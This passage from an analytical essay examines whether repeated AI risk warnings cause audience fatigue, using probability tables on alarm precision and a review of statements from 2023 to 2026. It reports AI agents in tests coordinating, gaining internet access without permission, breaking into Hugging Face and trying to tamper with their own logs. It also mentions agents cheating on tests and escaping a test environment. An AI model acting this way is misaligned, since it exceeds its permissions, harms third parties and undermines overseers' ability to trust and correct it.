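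Readers don't seem to want this negativity. In a news app that let people change how a story was presented, the most popular choice by far was a facts-only version, and hardly anyone asked for more negativity. In a 2026 survey of 48 markets, about four in ten people said they often or sometimes avoided the news, and they disproportionately blamed its negativity and repetitiveness. Capozza and colleagues suggest that competition for clicks may contribute to this avoidance, though the survey can't show that it does.

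Warners that also need their audience to act have less reason to sensationalise than a news outlet, which earns money from the click itself. People may also stop trusting a warner that exaggerates. But if they can't tell the sources apart, the careful warners lose as much trust as the one that exaggerated.

### Copies and independent warnings

Extra warnings can be useful, because agreement between independent sources is evidence. An alarm from the 90% detector multiplies the odds of the hazard by nine, since it is nine times as likely when the hazard is coming as when it isn't. A second alarm multiplies the odds by nine again if it comes from an equally accurate detector whose errors are unrelated to the first's, but it adds nothing if it only repeats the first alarm.

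| Alarms | Chance of the hazard if they are independent | Chance if they are copies of one alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 32% |
| 2 | 81% | 32% |
| 3 | 97% | 32% |

Someone who sees two alarms and thinks there is an even chance that the second is a copy should put the hazard at 45%.

Two independent sources can be worth following even when neither is worth acting on alone. Suppose each of two detectors has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 30%. One alarm raises the chance of the hazard from 5% to 14%, which is below the 20% needed for protection. If both sound, the chance is 32%. An audience that ignores every source with low precision would miss this joint warning. A second source's silence is also informative. If the false-alarm rates were 10% instead, and one detector sounded while the other didn't, the chance would return to 5%.

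This doesn't help the weak source in the pooled example. If the hazards it warns about also had a 5% chance of occurring before any warning, a warning that is true 5% of the time gives the audience no information, and neither does its agreement with another source.

Two agencies that read the same faulty river gauge can make the same mistake, so warnings from different agencies aren't always independent. News outlets also often repackage existing reports. Capozza and colleagues cite a finding that less than a third of what French online news media produced in 2013 was original reporting. A reader who treated each version of a report as separate confirmation would become far too confident in it.

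Accurate copies also take time to read. If the ten extra warnings in the pooled example were copies of the ten good ones, precision would stay at 40%, but an audience that had to read both sets would spend another 50 units of effort and gain 100 a month instead of 150. Copies are useful for reaching people who missed the original, and labeling them as copies would let everyone else skip them.

### What the remedies cost

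In the pooled example, four remedies would have these effects.

| Remedy | Audience's gain per month | What it may suppress |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | The good source's warnings |
| A cap of five warnings per source | 0 | Urgent repeats and independent confirmation |
| A deposit that drives out the weak source | 150 | Warnings about rare catastrophes |
| A digest of the good source's warnings | 195 | Anything the editor misjudges |
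| Source labels that take 1 unit to read | 130 | New sources |

A cap is easy to run, but it may reduce the number of warnings without making them more accurate. If both sources drop warnings at random, the remaining ten still have a precision of 22.5% and the audience still won't read them. The cap works only if the weak source loses more warnings than the good one, or if each source drops the warnings it is least sure of. A cap is better suited to stopping repetition. Anderson and de Palma find that limiting copies lets quieter senders be heard, but can hurt those with the most at stake because they can no longer repeat a message until it gets through.

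A flat charge selects the warners who gain most from being read, whose warnings may not be the most useful. A company selling protection will pay it more readily than a volunteer who has spotted a danger. Anderson and de Palma call the general problem "Gresham's law of junk mail", after the rule that bad money drives out good. In one of their examples, the half of senders with more to gain send only useless messages, and the other half send only useful ones. Once sending costs more than an eighth of the most any sender could gain from being read, the useful senders drop out, the reader stops reading and nobody sends anything.

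A refundable deposit is more selective. Van Alstyne and colleagues proposed that email senders post a bond and get it back only if the recipient likes the message. A sender of warnings could instead lose the deposit whenever the hazard fails to appear. If both sources gain 10 from each warning read, a deposit of 15 costs the good source 9 per warning on average and the weak one 14.25, so only the good one continues. But someone has to judge which warnings came true, and the deposit doesn't depend on the size of the possible loss. A warning with a 1% chance of preventing a loss of 10,000 is worth 75 to the audience after the costs of reading and protection, five times as much as one of the good source's warnings. Its sender would lose the deposit 99% of the time and would probably stay silent.

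The digest produces the largest gain because the audience reads one message instead of ten. An editor still has to read all twenty warnings and know which source is which, but one editor can do this for thousands of households. The editor's mistakes affect all of those households, and any delay leaves them less time to protect themselves. A digest that merges duplicates should also report how many independent sources agree, because their agreement is evidence for the warning.

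Digests can also weaken the sources they depend on. Capozza and colleagues describe a field experiment in which Google's AI-written summaries reduced clicks on ordinary search results by about 40% without improving users' experience. Another study they review found that the largest and most reliable publishers are more likely than others to block AI companies from collecting their articles, which leaves worse material for the summaries. A public agency is less vulnerable to losing clicks if its budget doesn't depend on visits to its website.

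Visible track records keep every warning available and let people choose among them, but each person has to read and understand the records. The evidence from news is mixed. Telling people how reliable their sources were led them to follow better ones, while credibility labels had little average effect on what people read. Labelling only some items can backfire, since warnings on some false headlines made people think the unlabelled ones were more accurate.

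When readers can tell sources apart, those sources may also have to inform them better. *Competing to Persuade a Rationally Inattentive Agent* describes a doctor comparing two companies' drugs. If studying research takes enough effort, she does best to study only one company's. That company then gains nothing by withholding information, because she can study its competitor's research instead and be just as likely to choose correctly. But when studying takes little effort, neither company has enough reason to reveal everything.

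A new source has no track record, and neither does an established source whose hazard has not yet occurred. An audience that reads only sources with proven records will never read a new source with a precision of 60% unless it occasionally samples messages from unknown sources, as it would to escape the inattention trap.

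## Are AI risk statements being tuned out?

People who warn that AI could cause a catastrophe have no record of true alarms, because no such catastrophe has happened. They have also issued many warnings since 2023. The models in earlier sections suggest an argument that audiences will by now have stopped listening:

1. Each statement takes effort to assess.
2. Audiences can't cheaply tell the informative statements from the rest.
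3. The earlier statements look like false alarms.
4. Reading the next one is therefore not worth the effort, so audiences stop.

If this argument is right, each new statement makes it harder for anyone who later has strong evidence of danger to be heard. All four premises have some support, but the third is weaker than it looks and the fourth holds only for some readers.

### The statements since 2023

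In March 2023, Elon Musk and many others working in AI signed a letter asking for a pause in its development. Two months later, as the Los Angeles Times (2023) reported, hundreds of business leaders and academics signed a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both won the Turing Award in computer science, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the signatories.

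In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost everything. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. Hinton and Bengio also signed this statement.

All the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, work for companies that build the most advanced AI. They warn that these companies may soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI progress. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026) reports 1,134 signatories on the first day, including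 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. The blogger Willison later quoted a total of 1,324.

Two longer pieces followed in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) then examined whether automated research could compress years of AI progress into months. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation. The next day, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argued that the proposals didn't go far enough.

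Amodei alone wrote four essays on AI risk in 2026. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the January essay was 38 pages long, and the fourth, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, appeared in June.

The five statements overlap in the people behind them and the evidence they use, so they don't amount to five separate confirmations. Hinton and Bengio signed the 2023 and 2025 statements and co-wrote the September paper, which has 22 authors. Three of their co-authors, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Dawn Song of Meta, had signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei and the September paper also rely on some of the same evidence.

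Open letters are also only one kind of warning, and a reader would discover an error in each kind differently.

| Kind of message | What a reader learns | What could show that it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter | Who shares a concern, and what they want done | Very little, if it gives no date or probability |
| Probability estimate | How likely someone thinks the catastrophe is | A long quiet period, but slowly |
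| Developer's risk report | What a company found when it examined its own models | Outside tests of the same models |
| Incident disclosure | What a system has already done | An independent investigation |

The most important disclosure of 2026 concerned an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI was running about 1,200 agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) on cybersecurity tests, each in isolation. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained internet access without permission, broke into Hugging Face and tried to tamper with records of their actions. People can dispute what the incident means, but it was an event, not a prediction, so it can't be a false alarm in the usual sense.

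### Reading is cheap, checking isn't

Most of these statements take almost no effort to read. The extinction statement is 22 words long and *Pacing the Frontier* about 160. The September paper is long and technical, but GovAI, the research organisation that published it, has condensed it into *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, which takes a few minutes to read.

Working out whether to believe them is much harder. One of the main questions Chan and colleagues ask is what happens once AI systems do all the research. More research labour speeds up progress, but each new idea is harder to find than the last. They summarise the balance between these two effects in one number, r. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below. One analysis they cite puts r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research, with a lot of uncertainty. If r stayed in that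 range and nothing else slowed progress, it would be ten times faster within about a year and a half.

A sceptical reader has to decide whether estimates from three research areas apply to a whole company, and whether another constraint, such as the computing power needed for experiments, would get in the way. If experiments need proportionally more computing power as models grow, the limited data suggest that better software alone couldn't cause an explosion. Chan and colleagues describe the evidence on this point as mixed.

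The best objection to the first premise is that effort often isn't what stops people. Much of the data that would settle these questions exists only inside AI companies, as Chan and colleagues point out, so a legislator's aide with a free month still couldn't check. If missing data are the problem, shorter statements won't help much. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide their research spending, how much of the research AI does and how fast it is progressing.

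### Telling the statements apart

Most of the support for the second premise comes from the warners' mixed motives. In 2023 the Los Angeles Times asked whether the extinction statement was a marketing ploy, and Amodei says Anthropic's warnings have brought accusations of hype and of trying to capture regulators. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* mentions that the company was preparing to go public when Amodei published his September essay. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, lists "marketing ploy" among the interpretations of the essay, though he takes Amodei at his word.

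Besides judging the motive behind a warning, a reader needs to know how likely the same people would be to issue it if the danger were small. If a company would issue the warning either way, the warning is no evidence of danger. If the company would be half as likely to issue it when the danger is small as when it is serious, the warning doubles the odds that the danger is serious. An executive who calls the product dangerously powerful may attract investors, which is a reason to say so even if the danger is small. Inviting outside inspectors into the company, as Amodei did in September, is a real burden, so the invitation is better evidence.

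O'Callahan (2026), a signatory, says in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* that every other signatory he knows is sincere. He suspects that some accusations of bad faith come from fear, because it would be disturbing if people really believed things were this serious. He can vouch only for the signatories he knows, and they could be sincere but wrong.

Signatures are also hard to interpret. The Decoder points out that the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* don't agree with each other, and their comments support this. Leo Gao of OpenAI writes of a "deadly race" and says survival depends on slowing it down. Laura Weidinger of Google compares AI to electricity and asks for more care in how companies introduce AI. Both want the option to slow down, but a reader can't infer from their signatures how likely either thinks a catastrophe is.

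The objection to this premise is that readers can roughly sort statements in seconds by looking at who signed them, and the signatories have changed. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes growing support from the companies' own co-founders and chief scientists for a cause that once belonged to AI sceptics, academics and local opponents of data centres. That makes the July statement news even to someone who had read all the earlier ones. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, treats the level of support as evidence in itself.

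Sorting by subject is less reliable. Willison compared *Pacing the Frontier* with another open letter from the same few days, about keeping AI models open for others to build on. Anthropic hadn't signed the second letter. A busy reader who files both under "AI companies sign letter" will probably learn little from either.

### What a quiet year proves

The calls for a pause in 2023 come closest to a false alarm. Companies went on building more capable models and no catastrophe followed. Amodei now thinks that a pause "made little sense back then", because the models were too weak to act coherently on their own or to deceive anyone to a significant extent, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time. In January 2026 he complained that the "doomerism" of 2023 and 2024 often used exaggerated language, but insisted that real danger was now considerably closer. Since Amodei is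 himself a leading voice warning about AI risk, an audience that hears him call earlier warnings premature can reasonably wonder whether his own are premature too.

But asking for a pause is different from predicting a disaster within the year, and the extinction statement contains no prediction. Even when a warning does give a small explicit probability, a year without a disaster is only weak evidence against it. *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* changes Aesop's story to argue that when no wolf comes, the villagers should ask how likely a wolf is and whether that probability justifies precautions, rather than conclude that the boy has lost his credibility.

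Suppose a warner says the chance of catastrophe is 5% a year, a sceptic says it is zero, and an audience at first thinks each is equally likely to be right. The table shows how much the audience still believes the warner after a number of years without a catastrophe. It also includes two warners who give higher chances.

| Quiet years | Warner who says 5% a year | Warner who says 20% a year | Warner who says 50% a year |
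|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 49% | 44% | 33% |
| 3 | 46% | 34% | 11% |
| 10 | 37% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 26% | 1% | Practically 0 |

Three years without the predicted event destroy the boldest warner's credibility but barely affect that of the most cautious, who puts the risk at 5% a year. Belief in the cautious warner would take about 57 such years to fall to one in twenty.

An incident can outweigh a long quiet period. If something like the Hugging Face attack is three times as likely when the warner is right as when the sceptic is, it cancels the evidence from about 21 quiet years. That ratio is only illustrative, and a sceptic could argue that careless testing explains the attack just as well, in which case it cancels nothing. How much the incident should change anyone's mind therefore depends on whether it came from uncontrollable technology or from negligence, a distinction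 Alberto calls irrelevant to the year's hacks, as it may be for his argument.

People don't necessarily reason like this. In one experiment by Caviola and colleagues, people considered warning less justifiable if the danger failed to appear, even though the warner couldn't have known that in advance. Judges and lawyers made the same mistake. So the third premise may accurately describe how audiences react, even though it is bad reasoning. But then the result shouldn't be called rational inattention, because the audience is underrating the warnings and loses by ignoring them.

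Stating a probability seems to help here, as it did with warnings of icy roads. In another of the experiments, people trusted a warner more and blamed them less after a danger failed to appear if the warner had given its probability. The extinction statement and *Pacing the Frontier* give neither a probability nor a date. This protects their signatories from being proved wrong but also keeps them from building a track record by being right.

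### When the hazard can happen only once

"They have been wrong every time" is a much weaker complaint about warnings of human extinction than about tornado warnings. Forecasters can count how many of their tornado warnings were false, but anyone alive to check past extinction warnings will find that humanity survived after every one. The observed false-alarm ratio is therefore always 100%, whether the world faced a one-in-ten danger every decade or was never in danger.

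It makes more sense to ask whether the evidence available at the time justified the alarm. When the possible loss is large enough, a precaution against a 5% danger is well worth taking, even though it will prove unnecessary nineteen times in twenty. The alarm would be a mistake only if the evidence didn't support a probability near 5%.

One way to judge the 5% is to look at the forecaster's record on other questions. If events the forecaster calls 5% likely happen about one time in twenty, that is some reason to trust the forecaster on a question that nobody can repeat, though perhaps not much if it is a very different kind of question.

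The other approach is to check what the warner expects to happen before the catastrophe. Amodei wrote in September that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028. Amodei's claim is harder to check, because he said only that a takeover could happen and testing it directly would be dangerous. Evaluators could still measure whether agents in 2027 had the necessary skills.

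Warnings may also change what happens. In his November essay, Amodei says he thinks the risk of disaster from AI depends heavily on what developers and governments do, and so isn't fixed like the odds of a dice roll. If he is right, a warning that works will be followed by a quiet period, and people may mistake the warning for a false alarm, much as the public does when a terrorist postpones an attack. But a warner can then explain away any outcome, by claiming that the precautions worked if nothing happens. To prevent this, a warner would have to say in advance what to expect with and without the precautions.

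### Whose decision could change?

A statement is worth reading if it might change what the reader does. Suppose a legislative committee could pass a law that costs 20 and would prevent a loss of 10,000. The committee puts the chance of that loss at 0.1%, so it does not pass the law. But it thinks one statement in fifty contains something that would raise its estimate to 1%. At 1%, the law would save 100 on average for a cost of 20, a gain of 80. Each statement is therefore worth 80 ÷ 50, or 1.6, before anyone opens it. That is 8% of the law's cost, far more than the cost of an aide's afternoon spent reading, so the committee should keep reading even though forty-nine statements in fifty will change nothing.

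Most people, by contrast, have no law to pass and no intention of changing their vote, so reading even a perfectly accurate statement may interest them but has no other benefit. They may well skip it for that reason, not because of false alarms, and better evidence wouldn't bring them back. The fourth premise's conclusion is most plausible for these people, but for them it doesn't depend on the other three premises.

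Regulators' staff read for a living, and much of what they receive is longer than an open letter, including developers' risk reports and accounts of incidents. They are probably more likely to be overloaded than to decide that warnings aren't worth their time. The reporting that Chan and colleagues propose would give them more to read, though a standard format would make companies easier to compare.

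Some readers also learn from these statements what their peers think. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave this as his reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier*, saying it "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need ways to coordinate. No company wants to slow down alone. A chief scientist who already believes in the danger learns nothing new about it from the statement, but does learn that counterparts at rival companies would support slowing down together. A repeated warning with new signatories can therefore be valuable to such a reader even if it contains no new evidence.

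### How audiences have responded

Nobody appears to have measured fatigue with AI risk statements directly, and the measures that are easier to collect are imperfect substitutes. Polls that repeat the same question every year can track how worried people are, but worry and attention can move in opposite directions, since someone who is already convinced has little reason to read another letter. The amount of news coverage reflects what editors think people will read. Signature counts show how many people want to issue a warning, not whether the public is paying attention.

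An experiment would have to measure attention, belief and support for action separately. It could give some people five earlier statements and others none, then show everyone the same new one. Reading time and later recall would measure attention, estimates of the danger would measure belief, and a choice between policies with real trade-offs would measure support. Giving half of each group a version with new evidence could also show whether people who had grown tired of the subject noticed it.

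Without such an experiment, we can only look at reactions, and the most prominent ones in 2026 look like opposition rather than inattention. By Alberto's account, President Trump rejected the slowdown that Amodei called for in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* attacked it as an attempt to hold back China's AI. Both had taken in the message. More attention to it wouldn't have won them over, and may even have strengthened their opposition.

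Support can also come one policy at a time. In November, Amodei praised the White House for setting up a line to China for reporting AI incidents, and for an accord with steps similar to his proposal to place outside evaluators inside companies. He had reason to see these policies as progress because they were close to his own recommendations, and there is no evidence that his essay caused them.

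The clearest response from legislators is a letter of 4 September, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), from the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on AI safety. They wrote that recent reports of agents cheating on tests and hacking companies "should serve as a warning shot to us all", and they called on AI companies to work together to prevent a catastrophe. But these lawmakers had already taken up the cause. The reactions of legislators who had shown no interest before the summer would be much better evidence about fatigue, and the letter doesn't cover them.

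It is harder to tell whether the public is tuning out. Alberto thinks that safety concerns went mainstream in September, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted about it. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* reports that Amodei's essay came only days after Anthropic researchers had warned that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". If the public had stopped listening completely, a resignation probably wouldn't have brought safety concerns into the mainstream. But one commentator's impression is weak evidence, and people who ignore open letters may still follow a story about someone quitting.

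Attention to AI risk also rises and falls with fashion. In his January essay, Amodei described a swing from talk of doom in 2023 and 2024 to talk of opportunity, and he thought the later talk ignored many of the dangers. A swing like that could look like fatigue in a graph of news coverage. By July, AI companies' staff were talking about danger again, so if audiences had tuned out, the change wasn't permanent.

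The agent incidents of that summer changed what the warners said more clearly than they changed how others responded. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, places the July letter about a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment. On the day of the letter, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that it might be time to slow down. Amodei gave the attack as one of two reasons for his September essay. The other was that AI had begun, roughly since the summer, to speed up its own development. Because the incidents and the acceleration came at about the same time, it will be hard to tell from responses before and after July which of them mattered, or whether people were simply responding to the warners.

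### Too few warnings?

Caviola and colleagues found that fear of blame holds people back from giving warnings, which suggests that society may hear too few warnings, rather than too many, about unlikely but very large risks.

In the first of the ten studies, 397 Americans imagined being experts who saw a 5% chance of an extremely dangerous new virus within three years. They could warn society and recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine. On a scale from 1 to 7, their willingness to warn averaged 4.56 if the public would know who they were and 5.25 if they could stay anonymous. Another study asked 500 AI researchers about two AI risks that were equally important to prepare for, one unlikely but severe and the other likely but moderate. The researchers worried more about being criticized for warning of the unlikely, severe risk.

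The difference in the first study is modest, and even the named experts were on average slightly inclined to warn. They were also only imagining the situation. Real warnings are at least consistent with the finding. When *Pacing the Frontier* came out, 267 of its 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, were anonymous, according to akrolsmir's copy of the list (2026). The Hill reports that six of the 13 current and former AI company employees who signed a letter in 2024 withheld their names. The preamble to the 2023 extinction statement, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), mentions that it can be difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks.

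Employees have reasons to hide their names other than fear of looking alarmist, though. The signatories of the 2024 letter complained about confidentiality agreements that stopped them from speaking out, and an employee may stay anonymous only out of fear of their employer.

Both arguments can be true, because the fatigue argument is about how many statements there are, while Caviola and colleagues study people who never make one. They found that people are much more willing to warn once others have done so, because they would share any blame. This could produce a long silence followed by many warnings at once. A letter with a thousand signatures exposes each signer to very little blame, but it tends to be general because it has to suit all of them. There may therefore be many joint statements but too few warnings in which an individual expert says what they have seen and how worried they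 are.

Fear of blame may also distort early warnings. The people who speak first tend to be those who think the danger most likely or who care least about their reputations. An audience that hears only from them will get a more alarming picture than a typical expert would give, and has some reason to discount it. If the more moderate experts also spoke up, the warnings would be more accurate on average.

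Caviola and colleagues suggest a system that lets experts issue warnings anonymously. Audiences rely on names to judge who is worth reading, so anonymity worsens the problem in the second premise. One version of the proposal partly addresses this by publishing the warner's evidence, reasoning and expertise, and perhaps the kind of organisation they work for, but not their name.

### Drafting a statement

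The models suggest that whoever drafts the next statement should start with a decision the reader can make. The 2023 signatories asked for a global priority, which no particular reader can decide on. *Pacing the Frontier* asks the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary, according to Fortune's (2026) summary, and the government can accept or refuse. Amodei's November essay gives legislators more to act on, because it lists five elements for a bill, including risk assessments and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. Members of the public who can't act on any of these proposals aren't the audience, and the drafter shouldn't count their inattention as a failure.

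The drafter should then say what has changed. Amodei's September essay does this well. He says near the beginning that two developments over the last few months convinced him, and he explains why he thought a slowdown was pointless in 2023. A reader who knows his earlier essays can find the new part in a minute. Had he only repeated his general concerns, that reader would have had to compare the essays to learn that nothing was new.

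Risk statements should also be as easy as possible to check, and being short doesn't guarantee that. Readers can score a statement that gives a probability and a date. Naming the observation that would lower the estimate also helps. Chan and colleagues nearly do this by setting out what kinds of data would show whether computing power is a bottleneck. If the key evidence is confidential, a trusted outsider who has seen it can do more for the reader than another page of argument. This is the strongest argument for putting independent evaluators inside companies.

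A large group will rarely agree on a probability, but its members can sign a short shared request and add their own estimates underneath. *Pacing the Frontier* already has space for personal comments, which 76 people had used soon after the launch. If each had given a probability, readers would know how much the signatories disagree and have 76 forecasts to check later.

Repeating a warning without new evidence is rarely a good idea, because it takes readers' time and makes them less likely to think the next one is worth opening. It can make sense when a new group signs, since their support is itself news, or when the audience never saw the original. In either case, the first line should say that the evidence hasn't changed.
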